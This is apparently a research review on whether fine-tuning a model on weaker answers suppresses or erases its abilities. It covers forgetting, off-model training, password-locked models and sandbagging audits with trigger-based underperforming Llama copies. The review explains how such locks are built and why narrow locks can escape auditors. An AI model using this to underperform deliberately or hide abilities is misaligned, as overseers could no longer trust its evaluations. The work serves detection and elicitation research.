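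In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, Palit and colleagues found that recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly eroded. When they subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline caused by changes specific to each fact. The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large shared shift leaves less of that length for the individual parts, which the model eventually needs to tell the new facts apart, so further training shrinks the shift.

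The same collapse appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of known facts later recovered if the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers, but never recovered if they followed a pattern, such as a link between the kind of product and the kind of manufacturer, because the shift kept helping the model predict answers. In both cases, Palit and colleagues could restore most of the lost recall by removing from each weight matrix the single direction that accounted for the largest part of its change. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but it did more than rewind the training, because once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

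If this mechanism carries over to weak imitation training, continuing with the same data is unlikely to bring back the strong behaviour. A weak model's answers share a style and some systematic errors, so a common shift towards them would stay useful. But weak targets also replace the strong answer to the same kind of question, which the experiments did not test. Their new facts were about different people and products, and never contradicted the old ones.

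### Traces in the activations

Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning may reveal a shared shift. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the two models across the texts.

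When they translated these differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Amplifying the differences and adding them back to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling that data. An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without these results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

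Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the topic its training examples share, lowering its loss by representing that topic all the time. Resetting the activations along the direction that represents the topic to their original values made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, and better on unrelated text in two of them. This suggests that part of the harm to other abilities came from a constant bias that can be removed.

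Training a model on weak answers to a single task might leave a similar trace, which would help an auditor detect the training. The trace wouldn't show whether the strong ability survived, and Minder and colleagues didn't test that. Such traces are also easy to reduce. In their experiments, adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or nothing to detect.

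### Training on a model's own samples

The source of the training text also affects how much a model forgets. Suppose a model trains on answers that it has sampled itself, with no selection. The average gradient of the log-probability at the start is

Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ_y ∇ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers y always add up to 1. Such training has no systematic effect at first. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, which moves probability between answers that the model already gives. Another model's answers can instead pull it towards text it would hardly ever have written.

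Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning that reaches similar performance on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ_y p_new(y) log₂ [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

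A task can be solved in many ways. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find a solution that diverges little from the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far from it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and attributed this mainly to training on the model's own current answers rather than to other features of the algorithm.

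Successful weak imitation training must cause some divergence from the original model. If the maths model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 on every problem and training lowers this to 0.2, the divergence is at least 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4), or about 0.48 bits per problem. These results suggest that weak imitation training would harm the model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning would. They don't establish what happens to the ability that the weak targets are meant to replace.

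A developer can also add the model's own samples to other training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalising changes in its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. When a model is trained to imitate weaker behaviour, this method could protect everything except the targeted behaviour, because replaying the model's strong answers to the same questions would counteract the training on weak ones.

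### The case for overwriting

Forgetting isn't always a reversible shift, even in the experiments that best support the suppression account. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole range of possible answers, recall declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing suddenly, as changes specific to each fact accumulated. Weak targets might have this effect if they cover many kinds of answer and have little in common. Long training also adds to the risk of irreversible forgetting. Luo and colleagues found that the internal representations of unused grammar rules eventually decayed.

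Limited capacity gives another reason to expect overwriting. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and argue that a small model trained on enough text has no capacity left. They pretrained a model with six million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter and then taught it more Spanish. It could improve only by getting worse at English, even when the training penalised changes to its old predictions. A model of the same kind trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss. Imitating a weaker model on one task may require little new information, so limited capacity might cause little overwriting in a large model with capacity to spare, but these experiments did not measure this for weak targets.

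Some dramatic examples of forgetting don't show that anything was overwritten. Marek and colleagues trained a small model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000, one after the other, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new one. They measured forgetting as a change in the model's outputs and didn't check how quickly it could relearn the old tasks.

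Low-rank fine-tuning can make suppression look more common than it is. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training learns only an addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA fine-tuning adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights. Because the matrices are narrow, the product can change the layer's output in only a few directions. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly, whereas after full fine-tuning the developer needs a saved copy to get the original back.

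However, a low-rank update doesn't necessarily disrupt behaviour less than full fine-tuning. In a test of a 205-million-parameter model, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less of the new maths material than full fine-tuning and forgot more of the original training text. A low score after LoRA training may therefore overstate the loss of an ability, and an easy recovery may overstate how well that ability would survive full fine-tuning.

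### Telling a redirected ability from an eroded one

If fine-tuning has redirected an ability through one shared change, undoing that change should restore performance across the whole task, including on questions that weren't used to find the change. Erosion damages individual items or steps separately, so each needs its own repair. A convincing test would find an edit that restores performance on one set of problems, apply it to another set, and compare it with a random edit of the same size. If the edit changed only a handful of neurons or one direction per matrix, it would be hard to argue that it had taught the model the ability again.

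A failed edit is less informative than a successful one, because the redirection may involve more components than the edit removed. The next step is to retrain the model and, if the capability is a skill, compare it with a control model that never had that skill.

Retraining is most informative when researchers repeat it at many points during the fine-tuning, as Zheng and colleagues did. If the model's score has settled at the weak level but a fixed amount of retraining still restores nearly all of its earlier performance, the ability is still there. If later versions of the model need more and more retraining, until they learn no faster than the control, the continued fine-tuning has eroded the ability.

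## Lost reasoning habits after training on another model's text

Fine-tuning a language model on another model's replies to everyday chat requests can make it worse at mathematics, even if the replies contain no mathematics. This is a form of off-model training, or supervised fine-tuning on text that a different model wrote. The model that wrote the text (the teacher) may be weaker or stronger than the model trained on it (the student). Any loss in mathematics is a side effect of training on chat replies, whereas training a model to imitate weak answers to mathematics problems directly rewards those answers.

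### Losses after chat training

In May 2026, researchers reported a series of such experiments in a forum post. They collected several teachers' replies to general chat prompts from the Alpaca dataset and trained students on these replies with low-rank updates. The students included three Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers gave each student four tests of 200 questions: IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions; MMLU, a multiple-choice test that a model can answer with a single token; MATH-500, a set of competition problems; and a set of Olympiad problems.

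The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Some did much worse on the two mathematics tests, which generally require long reasoning, though the drop varied widely between student-teacher pairs. Within MATH-500, scores fell most on the hardest problems. Alpaca contains a few simple maths problems, but removing them made no difference, so the students had probably not learned bad mathematics from their teachers' worked answers.

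The experiments test whether imitating another model can hide an ability without destroying it. They don't directly test training a model to imitate weaker behaviour, because no student trained on weak answers to competition problems. An ability that recovers easily after chat training might not recover after training aimed at that ability.

Forum posts don't go through peer review, so replication matters. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) come closest to an independent replication in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, although they thank some of the forum researchers for comments on a draft. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 examples of reasoning and replies by Claude Opus that expressed a philosophy of impermanence. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, fell from 70% to 48%.

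The loss in mathematics did not replicate as clearly. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice about animals that had been rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen3.5-4B itself. GPT-4.1's version lowered the student's GPQA score more. On 400 questions from MATH, a larger set of competition problems, the two versions lowered its score by about the same amount, and on MMLU there was no clear difference between them. Both sets of experiments thus found harm from training on another model's text, but not always on the same kind of test.

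### Weak teachers and strong teachers

Qwen students lost accuracy even after training on text from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models. The forum researchers also fitted a line to all the teacher-student pairs, and it predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher and student were equally good. A student might learn from a weaker teacher's chat replies to match that teacher's ability in other areas, such as mathematics, but this kind of imitation can't explain all of the losses.

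Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, but Llama models account for most of that relationship, because they are bad at mathematics and their text tends to harm other students. Without them, the correlation between the performance gap and the loss dropped to 0.389.

De la Fuente and Conmy partly separated the effect of a teacher's ability from that of its similarity to the student. They had several models rewrite the same GPT-4.1 replies about animal welfare and self-preservation, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. The untrained student scored about 73% to 74% on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% in the animal-welfare experiment and 68.9% in the self-preservation one. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, led to almost identical scores of 67.5% and 69.4%. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 led to scores between 57.1% and 60.4%. A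 teacher's similarity to the student seems to matter more than its ability.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a related result for a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores its tokens. The best teacher for a small Qwen model was not necessarily the strongest or the easiest to imitate. The experiment measured how much the student learned, but not what it lost.

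### Text that is hard to predict

Another model's text contains many tokens to which the student gives a low probability. Fitting them might move the weights erratically and damage unrelated abilities. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which is about training models to use websites, measures this difficulty as a "perplexity premium", the extra surprise per token compared with the student's own text:

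premium = −(1/|y*|) log p(y* | h) + (1/|y|) log p(y | h)

Here h is what the student has seen so far, y is its own response, y* is the teacher's response, and |y| is the number of tokens in y. If the student typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.8 and the teacher's tokens 0.4, the premium is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

In the forum experiments, how hard a teacher's text was to predict correlated only weakly with how much accuracy the student lost. Students trained on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers lost much less accuracy than those trained on chat replies, even though the lists were harder to predict. This may be because prediction errors on near-random digits don't push the weights in a consistent direction, much as students in the weak-to-strong experiments filtered out random errors in their labels.

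De la Fuente and Conmy found more support for this explanation. In their rewriting experiment, teachers whose text was harder for the student to predict did more harm, though they caution that the teachers also differed in other ways. They then repeated the training on Claude's philosophical replies, but excluded from the training loss the 5% of tokens to which the original Qwen3-32B gave the lowest probability. GPQA accuracy was 63.3% instead of 48%, which eliminated about 70% of the drop.

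Leaving out the surprising tokens doesn't isolate surprise as the cause, because the same tokens may also teach the student to reason differently. In the corrections that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* examined, the surprising tokens were mostly in the teacher's explanations of what to do, and they mixed its style with its content. How hard a text is to predict on average can also be misleading. A list of numbers is hard to predict but contains no reasoning to imitate, while a well-phrased explanation may be easier to predict and still change how the student approaches a problem.

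### The two-mode experiment

Fine-tuning on another model's text might also act like random noise in the weights, making the student a little worse at everything. An experiment in the forum post tested this by training a student on examples with two labels. Half were labelled "mode A" and preserved the student's usual way of answering, while the rest were labelled "mode B" and taught it to answer like the teacher. The student then took the tests with one label or the other in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation.

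The student lost accuracy in mode B but performed as well as before in mode A. Both scores came from the same weights, so general damage can't explain the difference. The student must have learned habits that the mode B label switched on, while its ability to solve the problems remained available in mode A.

The result is weaker evidence about training without labels. Half of the training examples rehearsed the student's own way of answering, as the password examples do in a password-locked model. This rehearsal could have protected mode A from damage that ordinary off-model training would cause. However, the rehearsed replies answered general chat prompts, so they probably did not teach the student how to solve competition problems.

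### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The forum researchers tentatively favour a fourth explanation, that the student starts to reason in a style it has not practised. By style they mean habits such as the order of steps, the checks a model makes and the notation it uses. Qwen models, for example, normally use LaTeX and Markdown formatting for mathematics, and often for chat as well, but they stopped after training on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Reinforcement learning had taught the models to solve problems in their own style, and they may solve fewer in another.

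This would explain why the lists of numbers did little harm, as they contain no reasoning style to copy. Tests on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B also fit this explanation. These models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The researchers trained them on direct replies only, then switched the reasoning on for the tests. The models lost less accuracy than with ordinary off-model training, presumably because the training had not changed how they reason.

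Another test used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt already calls for the behaviour the developer doesn't want the model to learn. The researchers put ten examples of Llama 8B's replies into the prompt during training and removed them for the tests. A student can predict Llama's style from these examples, so training should change its default style less. This prevented part of the loss in Qwen 235B and DeepSeek, but worked less well for Llama 70B and Qwen 4B. Ten examples of Qwen 30B's replies never helped, so the protection depended on showing the teacher's own style.

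An odd surface style isn't enough to cause the damage. When students were trained on their own replies, written under an instruction to talk like a pirate, they lost little or nothing except on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate talk. The explanation therefore has to rely on deeper habits, such as how a model breaks down a problem, which are harder to define and measure than formatting. The researchers describe each piece of their evidence as weak on its own.

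Other work from 2026 also points to a mismatch between the student and its training text. Huang, Yang and colleagues, in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, describe the difference in style between the two as the key problem in fine-tuning a model that already reasons well. Training on a teacher's solutions alone lowered performance on LCB-Pro, a programming test, by 3.25%. Training on solutions that the teacher and student each wrote parts of, taking turns, raised it by 11.25%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies training on the model's own current output as the key to transferring mathematical training to other subjects, whether the training uses rewards or supervised learning.

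### Missing reasoning and missing answers

Sometimes fine-tuning removes the written reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing complete reasoning sections when answering chemistry questions, while their accuracy on those questions rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who looked only at the chemistry scores would not have noticed the change.

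The cost appeared in school mathematics. With its default training format, Qwen3-8B produced a complete reasoning section for only 60% of the problems and solved 80% of them overall. When it did reason, it was right 98% of the time. These figures imply that it solved only about half of the other problems:

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53

The model could evidently still reason well, but it often didn't start reasoning or didn't finish. It may also have reasoned mainly on the easier problems, in which case the 98% overstates how well it would have done if it had reasoned on all of them.

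How the training data represented the missing reasoning affected how much reasoning the models kept. Qwen3-8B's default format put an empty reasoning section before each answer, which taught the model to produce one. When Twist and colleagues excluded the empty section from the loss, the model kept most of its reasoning on the mathematics and programming tests. Llama-R1-8B, however, did better with an empty section, which preserved reasoning on 71% of the chemistry questions, compared with none when the section was absent.

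These results show that training on direct replies can leave a model's reasoning style intact but make it less likely to reason at all. The forum researchers' test of Qwen's reasoning mode would not have fully measured any such loss, because they turned reasoning on themselves instead of letting the model start on its own.

A model that keeps reasoning may still not reach an answer. After de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights of Qwen3-32B on Claude's replies, only about 71% of its responses to GPQA questions contained a final answer, down from 98%. Allowing longer responses would have recovered few of the missing answers, because the model usually answered early or not at all. The questions it left unfinished were also harder for the original model. To avoid favouring the trained model for skipping them, de la Fuente and Conmy compared the two models on only the questions that the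 trained model had finished. The trained model was still less accurate, so unfinished answers explained only part of the loss in accuracy.

### Recovery with the student's own earlier text

If off-model training mainly replaces a student model's habits, training it on examples of its old habits should restore its scores. The forum researchers took students trained on Llama 8B's replies and briefly trained them on chat replies the students themselves had written before that training. This usually restored their performance on the mathematics tests quickly. General chat is unlikely to teach a model to solve Olympiad problems, so the ability was probably still there. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence for the style explanation.

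In a follow-up in June, they measured how many of these replies a student needs. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on Llama 8B's replies and then on its own earlier text, testing it on MATH-500 every ten steps. Its performance seemed to peak at the first test, after 320 examples. They had first fine-tuned the student to have hidden behaviours, so it differed slightly from the model in the original experiments.

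De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether any chat text would have the same effect. In one run, they mixed 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own replies to general prompts into the training on Claude's text, and GPQA accuracy stayed at 71.7%. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead, accuracy was only 38.9%, and barely half of the responses contained a final answer. The benefit therefore came from Qwen's own writing rather than from extra practice with general prompts. In an earlier run, training on Qwen's own replies after the harmful training brought accuracy back to 71.2%.

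A few updates can restore lost reasoning even when the damage did not come from training on another model's text. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, took models that had been trained repeatedly on the same solutions and restored their reasoning with twenty updates on the original model's chat replies, which contained almost no mathematics. Correct maths solutions worked even faster. Training on everyday instructions had cut one model's accuracy on competition problems from 95.4% to 59.3%. A single update on 32 solutions raised it to 84.7%, and five updates closed almost the whole gap to a model that had seen each solution only once.

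The forum researchers also tested whether the degraded student could recover without further training. They gave it the opening of the original student's answer to the same problem and let it continue. The opening of a good solution can give away part of the answer, so an improvement could just mean that the problem had become easier. To check, they also gave openings written by Qwen to Llama models. The openings helped the degraded Qwen student much faster than they helped the Llama models. This comparison is similar to using a control model that never had the capability, although the Llama models differed from the student in more than mathematical ability.

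Repeated sampling gave a less complete recovery. In best-of-N sampling, a problem counts as solved if at least one of N answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 96% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts. If the success rate per attempt has dropped to 0.1%, that chance is about 6%. The forum researchers compared Qwen 30B on the Olympiad problems before and after training on Llama's replies, sampling up to 64 answers per problem. The gap between the two versions narrowed as the number of answers increased, but did not close.

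The narrowing gap suggests that the degraded student could still find many solutions, but less often. This is weaker evidence than recovery after a single reminder, because repeated sampling also helps a model that succeeds only by luck. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the student lost some solutions for good, since they may just have become too unlikely to appear in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning, which depends on occasional successes, did not consistently restore the students' performance.

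### Training all the weights

Low-rank training can make a loss look easier to reverse, so the forum researchers repeated the experiment on the students with fewer than 100 billion parameters, this time training all their weights, again on Llama 8B's replies. The students lost accuracy in mathematics as before. Qwen recovered all the lost accuracy after training on its own earlier text, but Llama 70B recovered only part.

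Llama 70B was also the exception in the full-weight version of the two-mode experiment, getting worse in both modes while the Qwen students still performed well in mode A. The researchers suggest that text from Llama 70B and Llama 8B may be too similar for the student to tell the modes apart, but they could not explain why this would matter only when they trained all the weights.

The one case in which the forum researchers' reminder did not fully work fits poorly with the style explanation. Llama 8B belongs to the same family as Llama 70B, so its style should be less foreign to Llama 70B than to Qwen. In de la Fuente and Conmy's rewriting experiment, a teacher from the student's own family did no more harm than the student's own text, though that teacher was larger than the student. A smaller teacher from the same family might be a special case, because copying it could mean reasoning in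 a familiar style but less well, which would be close to weak imitation. The forum researchers didn't test this explanation, and results from a single student can't settle it.

De la Fuente and Conmy also compared low-rank and full-weight training. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA, which was about 70% before training.

| Training text | Low-rank training | Full-weight training |
|---|---|---|
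| Claude's replies | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Claude's replies, leaving the 5% most surprising tokens out of the loss | 63.3% | 56.6% |
| Claude's replies mixed with Qwen's own general chat replies | 68.7% | 65.2% |
| Replies on the same philosophy by Qwen itself | 60.6% | Not given |

Training on the student's own text preserved most of its accuracy under both methods. Leaving out the surprising tokens avoided only about 30% of the loss when all the weights could change, compared with 70% under the other method. The full-weight figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The last row suggests that who wrote the text isn't the only factor, because Qwen lost more than nine points after training on its own philosophical replies.

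### Dips that reverse with more training

Testing a model early in fine-tuning can exaggerate its loss of ability. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several pretrained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long, correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. On several tests outside mathematics, the models' scores fell at first and then recovered as training continued, often ending above the starting level. For example, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 44.1% on GPQA before training and 63.3% after eight passes through the data. Training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a different company's model, gave similar results.

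Early in training, the models wrote very long answers that repeatedly explored unproductive approaches, and their scores tended to be lowest when the answers were longest. Later answers were shorter, and the correct ones contained more checking. This fits the idea that a model first copies the outward form of a new reasoning style and only later learns to use it. Smaller models often kept writing long answers and improved little or not at all, even in mathematics.

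Training on another model's text doesn't always cause a visible drop in accuracy. Sheikh trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass over solutions by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and its accuracy on competition problems rose from 94.7% to 96.3%. The training changed the model's predictions only slightly.

More passes through the data helped Ren and colleagues' models. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a GPQA score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples, with the same number of updates. But Sheikh's results suggest that further training may undo a recovery achieved this way. After about eight passes through gpt-oss-120b's solutions, his model still solved 95% of the problems, but twenty updates on everyday instructions cut this to 33.7%. The model that had seen each solution once still solved 94.6%.

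The recovery also depended on good solutions. Ren and colleagues trained the same models on NuminaMath, a dataset whose solutions they consider low quality. By the end of training, Qwen3-14B-Base dropped from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH-500 and from 37.5% to 20.4% on a programming test. Qwen3-8B-Base dropped from 76.8% to 72.5% and from 29.1% to 7.9% on the same tests. This experiment is closer to weak imitation training than the chat experiments are, because the training text and one of the tests both covered mathematics. The loss was larger in programming, which the training data did not cover, than in mathematics. Ren and colleagues did not try to restore the lost accuracy with the models' earlier text, so the drop could reflect either a change of habits or lasting damage.

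## Models trained to show a capability only after a password

A password-locked model answers weakly by default and strongly after a password, so experimenters can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there. If an elicitation method fails to bring out the strong behaviour without the password, they can attribute the failure to the method rather than to a missing ability.

### The construction

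Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset with two halves:

D_lock = {(x, y) : x ∼ D, y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : x ∼ D, y ∼ π_strong(x)}

Here x is a problem drawn from the distribution D, y is the target answer, and pwd is the password, which appears before and after the problem. The answers in the first half come from a weak source, π_weak, and those in the second half from a strong source, π_strong. Both halves contain the same kinds of problem, so the password is the model's only cue for which kind of answer to give.

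Each task needs several models. For code, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder on GPT-4's solutions, and this copy wrote the strong answers. Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, wrote the weak ones. It first had to learn to imitate the strong copy, because a small pretrained model often makes no real attempt at a problem. The locked model started from the original Deepseek-7B-Coder and learned both kinds of answer together. Greenblatt and colleagues list these models for the four main tasks:

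| Task | Number of problems | Locked model starts from | Weak answers from | Strong answers from | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Coder, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Math | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Deepseek-7B-Coder after supervised and reward-based training | GPT-4's explanations |
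| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers | The correct answers |

The experiments used 10% of the problems to train the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for the final test, so the unlocking demonstrations covered problems that the locked model had not seen. The score is the share of problems that a model gets right when it always picks its most probable next token. In the third task, the model had to explain a mistake that GPT-4 had put into working code. Its explanation counted as right if a program that compares the meaning of texts rated it close enough to GPT-4's own explanation, which makes these scores less exact than the others.

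The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" If only the strong half had contained extra sentences, the model might have learned to answer well after any extra sentence. To prevent this, 80% of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a chess opening or a remark about swordfish, and the other 20% contained none.

The resulting locks withstood simple prompting. On the maths task, the model stayed locked when given up to ten solved problems, paraphrases of the password, or two well-known tricks for getting round refusals. Only text very close to the password raised the score. Greenblatt and colleagues don't expect their locks to withstand stronger attacks, because they made no special effort to harden them. Still, an auditor who relied on simple prompts would have wrongly concluded that the ability was missing.

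### Why the strong behaviour survives

Training on this dataset minimises the sum of two average losses, with ℓ as the loss on a single answer:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y_weak)] + E[ℓ(θ; pwd + x + pwd, y_strong)]

A password-locked model is trained to give weak answers without the password and strong answers with it. If an update damages the model's ability to give strong answers, the loss on those answers rises, and later updates reduce it again. Training only on weak answers has no such correction. The strong behaviour survives in password-locked models because the training maintains it, so its survival there isn't evidence that it would survive training on weak answers alone.

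Training a model to perform well with the password can also add to its ability. On the coding task, the locked model learned from a copy that had been trained on GPT-4's solutions, so with the password it may have solved problems that the original Deepseek-7B-Coder could not. In weak imitation training, by contrast, the strong behaviour is what the model did beforehand.

### Unlocking with a few demonstrations

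In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that very little training on good answers undid most of these password locks. On tasks that need a long answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The demonstration could be showing the model which of its two learned ways of answering to use, since one solution to one coding problem can hardly teach a model to solve hundreds of unrelated problems.

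When Greenblatt and colleagues had fewer demonstrations, they trained the model on each one more times. With k demonstrations, for k below 256, they compared runs of 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes through the data, so a model given only one demonstration trained on it at least 256 times. They reported results for the run length with the best average test score, which makes the results slightly optimistic.

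MMLU was the exception and took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer is less informative than a full solution and easier to memorise. A choice between four equally likely letters carries only two bits, and a model can raise the probability of B on one question without changing how it answers any other. A written solution has hundreds of tokens, and a strong solution differs from a weak one in many of them.

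For explanations of faulty code, the score rose quickly but stopped well below its level with the password, probably because of the demonstrations used. The locked model had learned this task from a copy improved by reward-based training, which did better than a model that only imitated GPT-4's explanations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used that copy's answers as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to its score with the password.

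Training on mediocre demonstrations recovered less of the hidden capability. Locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers scored between Llama 7B's level and their own full score, however many answers they trained on. This training is itself weak imitation, applied to a model that already imitates an even weaker source, so it raises the model above the worst answers but towards a level that is still below its full capability.

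Stopping training early didn't recover the models' full ability. A model might briefly use that ability before settling at the demonstrator's level, so Greenblatt and colleagues tracked the scores of locked models during training on several demonstrators of middling ability. Scores rose above their final level in only one case, maths with Llama 7B, and only slightly. The researchers also built locked models with a second password that produced middling answers. These models matched a middling demonstrator faster and more closely than those with one password. If a model has already learned to give middling answers, training on middling demonstrations seems to bring out that behaviour instead of the strong behaviour.

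### Unlocking across subjects and passwords

An auditor may have good demonstrations for some problems but not for the ones that matter. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked models with 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on all domains. In maths, demonstrations from algebra alone worked as well as a mixture of algebra, geometry and number problems, and training on one difficulty level carried over to the others. When a model was locked on both code and maths, demonstrations of either one improved its performance on the other. On MMLU, transfer was usually good but depended on the subject.

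Unlocking spread across domains even when each had its own password. These models had learned to answer weakly when given another domain's password, so they could in principle have kept a separate switch for each domain. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that general correctness is a more prominent feature for the model than correctness in a particular domain such as biology. Separate passwords also worked less well than a single one, as the models scored higher when the password was missing and lower when it was present, especially where they could not easily tell the domains apart.

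Without the password, the model also answered weakly on a category of problem left out of the locking data, and training on demonstrations from that category unlocked the model no faster than usual. If training a model to imitate weak answers without a trigger generalises in the same way, it could lower scores on subjects that the training data didn't cover.

Another variant used no literal password, which makes it closer to weak imitation training. The model learned to give strong answers to maths problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish, which also used a different notation for formulas. Training on a few correct Spanish solutions then unlocked it as easily as an ordinary password-locked model. The strong behaviour could thus transfer to a format in which the model had only been trained to give weak answers, although the English half of the data had kept the underlying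 mathematics in use.

### Larger models and a better control

These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested much larger ones in an exercise where one team built underperforming models and another tried to identify them. They trained two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unless a trigger was present. One copy, Cedar, underperformed broadly. It learned to match the smaller model's full probability distribution over tokens on school mathematics and general text, and the imitation carried over to tests outside its training data. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles that involve software tools. Its trigger was a small change in how the prompt laid out the list of tools.

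Training on one correct demonstration from a Claude Opus model restored both copies' performance on the task the demonstration came from. As in the earlier work, the training made many passes over the demonstration and kept the version with the highest score. Demonstrations from most tasks also improved Cedar's performance on the other tasks. One from a graduate-level science test raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 percentage points. Oak showed almost no transfer between tasks. A demonstration from a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not change its score on the hacking puzzles. An auditor who trains a model on harmless tasks may therefore miss a narrow lock.

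Taylor and colleagues also gave demonstrations to models without hidden capabilities. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 10 points on one group of reasoning problems. Cedar and Oak learned to imitate this model, so it can serve as a control that never had the stronger capability. However, a 70B model may learn more or less from one example than an 8B model.

Gains beyond the password score also suggest that elicitation can teach a model something new. The trigger raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. If the score with the trigger counts as the strong score, the recovered fraction is 35/13, or about 2.7, so most of the gain from the demonstration can't come from removing the lock. This was clearer in noughts and crosses, where the computer opponent always played the same way. A model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration,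 and most models approached a perfect score whether or not they had been underperforming.

### Unlocking with weak answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models further on a few answers from the weak source that the models already imitated. This should have had no effect, but on two of the four tasks the score rose slightly above the level that training on many such answers would produce. They call this *weak sample unlocking*.

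The strength of the effect depended on how the researchers built the password lock. In an early version of the MMLU experiment, the strong half of the data contained another model's probabilities for each option, and this lock was much more sensitive to weak answers. Replacing the probabilities with the correct answers largely removed the effect. The researchers found no reliable remedy for the other tasks.

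They treat the effect as a minor artefact. It was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest after four times as many passes through the data as they used for those demonstrations, so it can explain only a small part of the main results. It also does not seem to explain why training with rewards succeeded, since that worked well in settings without the effect too.

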